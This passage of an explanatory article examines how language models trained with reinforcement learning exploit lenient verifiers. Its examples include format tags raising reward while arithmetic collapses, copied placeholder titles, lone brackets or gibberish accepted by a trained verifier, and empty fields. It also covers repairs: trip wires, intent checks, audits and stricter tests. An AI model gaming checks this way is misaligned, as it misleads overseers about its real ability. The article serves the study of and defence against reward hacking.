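| 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

The reward, shown in the second column, reached its maximum while the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The reward didn't penalize wrong answers. Once all eight responses to a problem have the tags, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and can't restore the model's arithmetic.

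This was a single run of a very small model, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to other runs or models. But the reward did affect the outcome. In another run that gave correct answers a weight of 0.7 and the tags 0.3, tag use rose from 39.0% to 83.8% and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%.

A third run shows how a score can combine mathematical ability with formatting. The model earned reward only for a correct answer between the tags, and its score rose from 10.0% to 27.0%. Over the same period, its use of the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, and the share of tagged answers that were correct rose from 24% to 30%. If that share had stayed at 24%, better use of the tags alone would have raised the score to 21%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from formatting.

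### Wrong answers without any gaming

Even if a verifier accepts an agent's errors, the agent may not have learned to exploit it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, encountered this problem when it tried to make models cheat. *Investigating reward hacking* describes how the group built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploitable verifier, plus a secure verifier for comparison. The difference between the exploitable and secure verifiers' rewards was supposed to measure hacking.

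The group trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the run it presents, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that growth overstated the hacking, since many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the problem with bugs that the tests didn't cover.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much harm such bugs do. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark. One group earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of roughly a hundred tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang chose the main comparison before collecting the data.

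After 400 steps, the group with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the larger test set, it was 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The two groups had almost equal ability, but one earned clearly more reward because its verifier was more lenient.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. Judged by written rules, 47.57% of them were wrong. Many of the others had failed for reasons other than model error, such as a defective test or an invalid input, so the stricter tests weren't fully reliable either.

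None of the wrong programs that passed the tests showed signs of a deliberate attempt to evade them, and passes by wrong programs became no more common during training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. These results come from a short training run on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models might learn to produce more wrong programs that pass.

### Grue, quus and the forty nouns

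Even if the verifier makes no mistakes and the agent writes plenty of plurals, a perfect score doesn't prove that the agent follows the intended rule, because many rules are consistent with any finite set of checks. Philosophers illustrate this problem with the invented words "grue" and "quus".

Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for objects that are either green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two generalizations disagree about emeralds first examined after that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that learning from experience requires some way to separate the predicates we can extend to new cases from those we can't.

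The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* presents a version of Saul Kripke's arithmetic example in which someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person had done before fits both functions.

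In a toy language with 40 nouns, an agent might use either a plural or a singular verb with each plural noun, which makes 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. Only one is the intended rule. If the agent gets 30 different plural nouns right, 2¹⁰ patterns remain, or 1,024, and each further noun halves that number. A singular sentence passes vacuously and eliminates no patterns, so all 1.1 trillion remain possible after a thousand such passes.

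This proves that a score alone can't establish a rule that extends beyond the cases tested. It doesn't prove that the agent follows one of the odd patterns, or that they are all equally likely. A network that gets 30 plurals right will often get the next one right too, because it uses the same parameters for every noun. How often this happens has to be measured, and the guessing-game agents of Kottur and colleagues show that the rate can be lower than hoped.

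The argument also applies to held-out tests and school exams, so it isn't an objection to verifiers in particular. In the toy language, a tester can try all 40 nouns. Kripke's skeptic would still ask what makes it true that the agent "means" one rule rather than another, but an experimenter who only wants to predict the agent's verbs doesn't need to answer that question.

Vacuous passes are related to a puzzle from Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe fits the second statement, so it seems to support the first. Similarly, "The dog barks" satisfies the plural rule only because it has no plural subject.

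For the toy agent, the probability of a singular sentence is 1 − a, where a is the trigger rate. This probability doesn't depend on conditional compliance, so if the tester knows the trigger rate, a singular sentence is no evidence for or against compliance.

If the tester doesn't know the trigger rate, singular sentences can be evidence that the agent hasn't learned the rule. In the earlier example of dropping plurals versus learning them, two agents scored 98.5%. The first had a trigger rate of 1.6% and a compliance of 3.6%, and the second had a trigger rate of 27% and a compliance of 94.5%. Suppose a tester doesn't know which of the two agents they have and sees ten singular sentences in a row. The first agent would produce ten in a row 85% of the time, and the second 4.3% of the time. The ten sentences therefore favor the agent that hasn't learned the rule by about 20 to 1, even though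 none of them contains an error.

### When a score is good evidence

Low scores are often easier to interpret than high ones. If a verifier accepts every correct output, any errors it also accepts can only raise the score, so the share of correct outputs can't exceed the score. In the toy language, an agent that scores 32% breaks the agreement rule in at least 68% of the cases where the rule applies, even if the verifier misses some violations.

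But many verifiers reject correct outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In the GSM8K experiment, the same untrained model scored 10% when the answer had to be between the tags and about 26% when the checker took the last number in the response. The first score was lower mostly because the model ignored the tags.

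High scores can also reflect real progress. In the bandit runs of Moya and colleagues, correctness rose along with reward when only a tenth of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. Zhang's models improved on held-out tasks with either set of tests. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the effect of random errors depends on whether the factor 1 − w − r from the score formula is positive. If it is, the verifier accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, and errors mostly slow training down. Otherwise, more training won't help and may make the agent worse.

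Verifier errors that the agent can learn to trigger are more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. Egashira and colleagues trained models with verifiers that accepted any response containing a particular word. A model trained with "Certainly" learned to open with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while one trained with "python" wrote Python-like code and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct answers was 85.6% after training with a faultless verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

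Both verifiers had the same kind of flaw, but only one of the words came with a habit that caused arithmetic errors. An experimenter who knew only how often each verifier erred before training could not have predicted this difference.

### What a score licenses

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a large sample of outputs. What follows depends on what else the experimenter knows.

| What the experimenter knows | What a score of 80% licenses |
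|---|---|
| Nothing about the verifier's errors | The verifier accepts about 80% of the agent's outputs |
| The verifier accepts every correct output | At most 80% of the outputs are correct |
| The verifier rejects every wrong output | At least 80% of the outputs are correct |
| The verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones | About 82% of the outputs are correct |
| The verifier makes no mistakes, and the rule applies to every output | The agent follows the rule 80% of the time |
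| The verifier makes no mistakes, accepts every output without the trigger, and the trigger occurs in 25% of outputs | The agent follows the rule 20% of the time when it applies |

Each of these claims applies only to the policy that produced the sample, on prompts from the same source. With 1,000 independent outputs, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way from chance alone. None of the rows supports a claim about kinds of cases missing from the sample.

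The error rates in the fourth row have to come from the agent's own outputs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weaker models and 83% of those from stronger ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward.

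## Can the verifier be rewritten so that the rule must be learned?

Rewriting a verifier cannot make the intended rule the only way to pass, because any finite set of checks fits many rules. But an experimenter who knows where the verifier fails can rewrite it to reject the easy alternatives, and the intended rule may then be easier for a network to learn than the remaining alternatives.

### Repairing the toy checker

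The obvious first repair is to reject any sentence without a plural noun. "The dog barks" now earns nothing, and the score becomes ac, the trigger rate multiplied by conditional compliance. In the earlier model of training, where one number, u, sets the trigger rate and another, v, sets compliance, following the new gradient gives

du/dt = a(1 − a)c,

dv/dt = ac(1 − c).

Both rates are positive, so the agent no longer gains anything by dropping plurals. Under the old checker, an agent that started with 2.9% of its plurals right reached a score of 98.5% while still getting 3.6% right. Under the new one, the same agent reached 98.5% with a trigger rate of 99.3% and a compliance of 99.2%. Learning starts slowly, because only 2% of the agent's sentences pass at first and about 85% of GRPO groups of eight therefore contain no accepted sentence to learn from.

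In that model, the agent has one compliance rate for all plural nouns, but a real agent can learn a single sentence instead. If it writes "the dogs bark" every time, it scores 100% while showing only that it can handle one noun. The repair also removed the reward for singular sentences, so an agent that puts a plural verb after every noun passes too, although it would write "the dog bark" if it ever used a singular.

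The next repair is to require variety across a batch of sentences, since a single sentence can't be repetitive. Suppose the checker accepts a batch of 40 only if each sentence has a different plural noun. The agent can put each noun into the template "the … run" and never has to choose a verb. If the checker also requires different verbs, the agent can draw a plural noun from one list and a plural verb from another. With 40 of each, all 1,600 combinations are correct, but the agent still hasn't learned agreement, because its choice of verb doesn't depend on the noun.

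The batch has to mix singular and plural subjects. To pass, an agent must then match its verbs to its nouns, at least in short sentences. But it may have learned to match the verb to the nearest noun, in which case it would write "the dogs near the tree barks". As long as the agent picks its own sentences, it can avoid this error by leaving out phrases like "near the tree".

The experimenter can remove that choice by supplying the start of each sentence and rewarding the agent for continuing it correctly, which turns the forced-trigger test into a training reward. The trigger rate is 1 on plural openings, so the score on those openings equals conditional compliance. If half the openings are singular, an agent that always uses plural verbs scores 50% overall.

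This works for the openings supplied, but if they contain only 30 of the 40 nouns, the agent can memorize the verb form for those 30, much as Kottur and colleagues' guessing-game agents memorized a code for each training object. The agent may also go back to writing about one dog when it chooses its own subject.

| What the checker demands | A policy that still scores 100% |
|---|---|
| A plural verb after any plural noun | Write only singular sentences |
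| A plural noun in every sentence | Write "the dogs bark" every time |
| A different plural noun in every sentence | Swap nouns in "the … run" |
| Varied nouns and verbs, with singular and plural subjects | Match the verb to the nearest noun, and keep sentences short |
| A correct continuation of each supplied opening | Memorize the verb form for each supplied noun |

The policies in the right-hand column get harder to learn from top to bottom, until memorizing is about as much work as learning the rule. Adding new nouns and phrases to the openings makes memorizing harder still. More frequent feedback alone may not help, since about half of the FrozenLake agents trained with a shaped reward still never exercised the reset clause.

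### An intent check and trip wires

Written constraints need a similar repair. A checker that counts words has to be combined with something that evaluates the content of the answer. CALIF used the original model's likelihoods for this, and *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a judge.

Their reward is 1 only if a response passes every check. Scripts verify things like length and format, and the judge uses checklists for softer constraints such as style. A last check, IntentCheck, ignores the surface constraints and tests whether the response does what the user wanted.

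Guo and colleagues also built "trip wires", prompts that invite the model to cheat in a recognizable way. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and gives <<title>> as the example. A model that copies the example passes the script without writing a title. Other trip wires detect dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of these prompts whose responses show at least one such pattern.

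The trip wires never affect the reward. If they did, the model could learn to avoid the four patterns and cheat in a fifth way, and the hack rate would stop being informative.

Without IntentCheck, the model was asked to state, in capitals and with some italics, the sentiment of a review of a closed restaurant. It wrote "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with several of the words in italics. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the scripts alone raised the hack rate to as much as 65.74%. Guo and colleagues credit IntentCheck with reducing the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate remained high with a KL penalty but no IntentCheck.

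A run without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, the ordinary benchmark, while the best model trained with the full system scored 87.43%. Choosing between them by IFEval alone would therefore have favored the model that cheats more.

The full system still taught the 7-billion-parameter model a good deal. Its IFEval score rose from 72.64% to 83.73%, while its average on 12 general benchmarks stayed about the same (66.95 before, 67.18 after). On FollowBench, a separate test of instruction following, its average rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but its score for constraints on content fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. This drop is worrying because IntentCheck was supposed to protect content.

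The 7.60% may overstate how common cheating is elsewhere, because the prompts are designed to tempt the model. It may also leave out some cheating, since the scripts recognize only four kinds. An intent check helps only when an answer doesn't fulfill the request. If the request is "write a grammatical sentence", "the dog barks" fulfills it, so the all-singular agent passes this verifier too.

### Auditing accepted answers

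Another approach is to leave the verifier unchanged and have someone check a sample of the answers it accepts. Moya and colleagues call this check an audit and assume that it reveals whether an answer is really correct. They use the results to correct each training update.

Let g be the gradient of the verifier's reward, and h the gradient of the probability of the hacks that the audits have found. Moving against h makes those hacks rarer. But outputs share parameters, so it can make correct answers rarer as well, which happened at first in one of the bandit experiments. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that lies along g,

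h⊥ = h − (h · g / |g|²) g,

and train in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is at right angles to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces. Hacks then become rarer and correct answers more common whenever

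λ|h⊥|² > h · g.

The right-hand side is the rate at which the verifier's reward alone would increase the probability of hacks. The correction has to outweigh it.

A second part of the theorem limits the hacked share, q, over a whole stretch of training. It needs two further conditions. One is that |h⊥|² is always at least κqJ, where J is the acceptance rate and κ is some positive constant, so that the correction never becomes too weak. The other is that the pressure from the verifier's reward on the log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers never exceeds some number D. Then

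q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−λκt) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The first term is what remains of the initial hacked share, and it shrinks toward zero. The second is the share that the continuing pressure can sustain. For example, with D = 0.2 and λκ = 1, the upper bound on the hacked share approaches 5%.

In the digit task, only 2.2% of answers were correct after training with plain GRPO. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. When each accepted answer had a one-in-four chance of being audited, 95.2% were still correct.

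The second result is more useful, because an experimenter who can audit every accepted answer could reward correctness instead. The theorem doesn't cover partial audits, but they can work if the hacks they find resemble the ones they miss. The hacks here were probably similar, because the prompts offered one obvious hack, copying the hint. If every hack were different, auditing a quarter of them might teach the model much less about the rest.

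These audits would not correct the all-singular agent, because all its sentences are correct and h would stay at zero. The auditor would have to record whether the rule applied instead of whether the sentence was correct. One could then replace hacks with vacuous passes in the formulas above, and a trigger counter could audit every output with almost no computation. The agent would still need to write some correct plural sentences for the correction to favor. Moya and colleagues did not test this variant.

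### Replacing the rules with a trained verifier

Hand-written checks are rigid, and one alternative is to use a model that interprets the answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach in mathematics.

Three widely used rule-based verifiers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they also rejected many correct answers. On one dataset, they accepted only 78% of a strong model's correct answers. A program that compares strings may, for instance, fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

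Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck every answer the rules rejected. The checker was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, used without further training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this hybrid verifier averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But when they used it in training, the reward suddenly jumped after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Accuracy on the benchmarks then collapsed, and even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6.

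The verifier had been tested on answers that models normally give, so the test did not include a bracket as the answer to a mathematics problem. Training reinforces any answer the model tries that the verifier accepts, including answers that no test set contains.

The effect of adding a check also depends on how the checks are combined. IFDecorator requires a response to pass every check, so adding one can only shrink the set of accepted responses. The hybrid verifier accepts an answer that satisfies either the rules or the model. The model is there because the rules reject too many correct answers, but the verifier then also accepts any wrong answer that the model accepts.

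Huang and colleagues went on to attack a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems.

| Verifier | Accepts empty symbols such as "{" | Accepts misleading opening phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

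The first row is surprising because the model trained with that verifier never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect the model wasn't strong enough to find the flaw. If so, a better model may exploit a verifier that went unexploited in one training run.

xVerify-3B gives a verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning first, which leaves less for a fake answer to derail. In a training run with this verifier, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. So a trained verifier doesn't have to fail. Its accuracy on ordinary answers just isn't a good guide to whether it will.

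### When every output is valid

An experimenter could also make it impossible to break the rule. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program checks what the agent has written so far and blocks any next token that could not lead to a valid output. After "the dogs", it would block "barks". The agent then writes only correct sentences, even if it has not learned the rule.

Blocking invalid tokens is useless for training by itself. If every output is valid, a verifier that checks validity gives them all the same reward, and there is nothing to reinforce. The program that blocks tokens applies the rule, so the agent doesn't need to learn it. The agent could also still write only singular sentences.

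The reward must therefore measure something else. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores from a frozen copy of the model. The direct reward is the average log probability of the output given the input, computed without blocking any tokens, so it favors outputs that the model would have been likely to produce anyway. The reverse reward is the average log probability of the input given the output, so it favors outputs from which one could reconstruct the input.

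Each reward has its own loophole. One task was to find the names in a sentence and sort them into four fields for people, organizations, locations and other names. The grammar allows any field to be empty, so an empty field is always valid, as is a sentence without a plural. The results below are for a 1-billion-parameter model. F1 combines the share of the model's entries that were right with the share of the names it found.

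| Training reward | Fields left empty that should have had a name | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56% | 43.5 |
| Direct only | 23.71% | 59.7 |
| Three-quarters direct, one-quarter reverse | 7.88% | 62.5 |
| Reverse only | 2.12% | 54.8 |

The direct reward nearly tripled the number of fields the model wrongly left empty. With the reverse reward alone, the model left few fields empty but had a lower F1, probably because it filled in names that didn't belong there. Mixing the two rewards worked best. Across three tasks and three model sizes, an equal mixture was the only one of the three main settings to beat the untrained model every time, by 9.8 points on average.

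F1 rose by 16 points under the direct reward, even though the number of empty fields also increased. An agent can evidently learn a shortcut and the task at the same time, and a single overall score would have shown only the improvement.

### A hardened test suite that changed little

So far, what the verifier accepted has mattered a great deal. The strongest evidence that it may matter little comes from Zhang, who compared two sets of tests for the same programming tasks and found that the more lenient set gave more reward but did almost no harm to performance on new tasks.

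The result is hard to dismiss because both groups of runs used the same five random seeds and differed only in their tests. A program generated the larger test set, which replaced MBPP's original tests. For 313 of the benchmark's 378 tasks, the two sets have no tests in common.

Zhang also decided in advance that the original tests would count as harmless only if they lowered performance on 292 new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. The drop was 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. The upper bound was also below 1.5 points for two other small models.

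The original tests rewarded bad programs. About 15% of the programs they accepted failed the generated tests, and nearly half of those were actually wrong. In 11.9% of the GRPO groups where any program passed the original tests, all the programs that passed failed the generated ones, so the update favored them. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the generated tests hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with the other two models either, although for one of them the comparison would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

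Neither group learned much, which is one reason for caution. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the rest. A loss of 0.75 points, which is consistent with the data, would be about a third of the total gain. If the model learned more during training, lenient tests might also reduce the gain by more.

### When does repair matter?

Three comparisons trained the same model with a lenient verifier and with something better, and their results are far apart.

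| Task | Accepted errors at the start | Same trick works on other prompts? | With the lenient verifier | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing digits | more than half of accepted answers | yes, copy the hint | 2.2% correct | 97.2% correct |
| Sorting trains | few | yes, list the trains | roughly 35% shortcuts | almost none |
| MBPP programs | about 7% of accepted programs | mostly not | 0.20 points worse on new tasks | (baseline) |

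Accepted errors can be harmful even when they are rare at the start. In the train task, Helff and colleagues saw no gap between their two verifiers for the first 250 steps, but then the lists came to dominate the responses. The MBPP result does fit the view that initially rare errors are harmless, as does the bandit experiment in which correctness rose when only a tenth of the accepted responses were hacks.

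The outcome is better explained by whether one habit earns reward on every prompt. A model that learns to copy hints or list trains can use the same trick on the next prompt, so each reward makes it more likely to use the trick on all of them. The wrong MBPP programs were mostly real attempts at the task that contained a bug. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different. Rewarding one of them does little to encourage a different bug in a different task, while the correct programs have more in common. This is still a guess, because there are only three comparisons and they also differ in model size and subject.

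Zhang's method finds weak tests before training and takes little compute. An experimenter samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the better ones. This count predicted quite well which tasks would later reward bad programs (rank correlation 0.80), and repairing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of the problem. But the method finds only errors that the untrained model already makes. It would probably have missed the lists of trains, so an experimenter should repeat the count during training.

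By this reasoning, repair should matter for the all-singular agent. Writing about one dog works on every prompt that leaves the subject open, and an untrained model does it often. The calculation for the first repair supports this, but only for an agent that treats all plural nouns alike.
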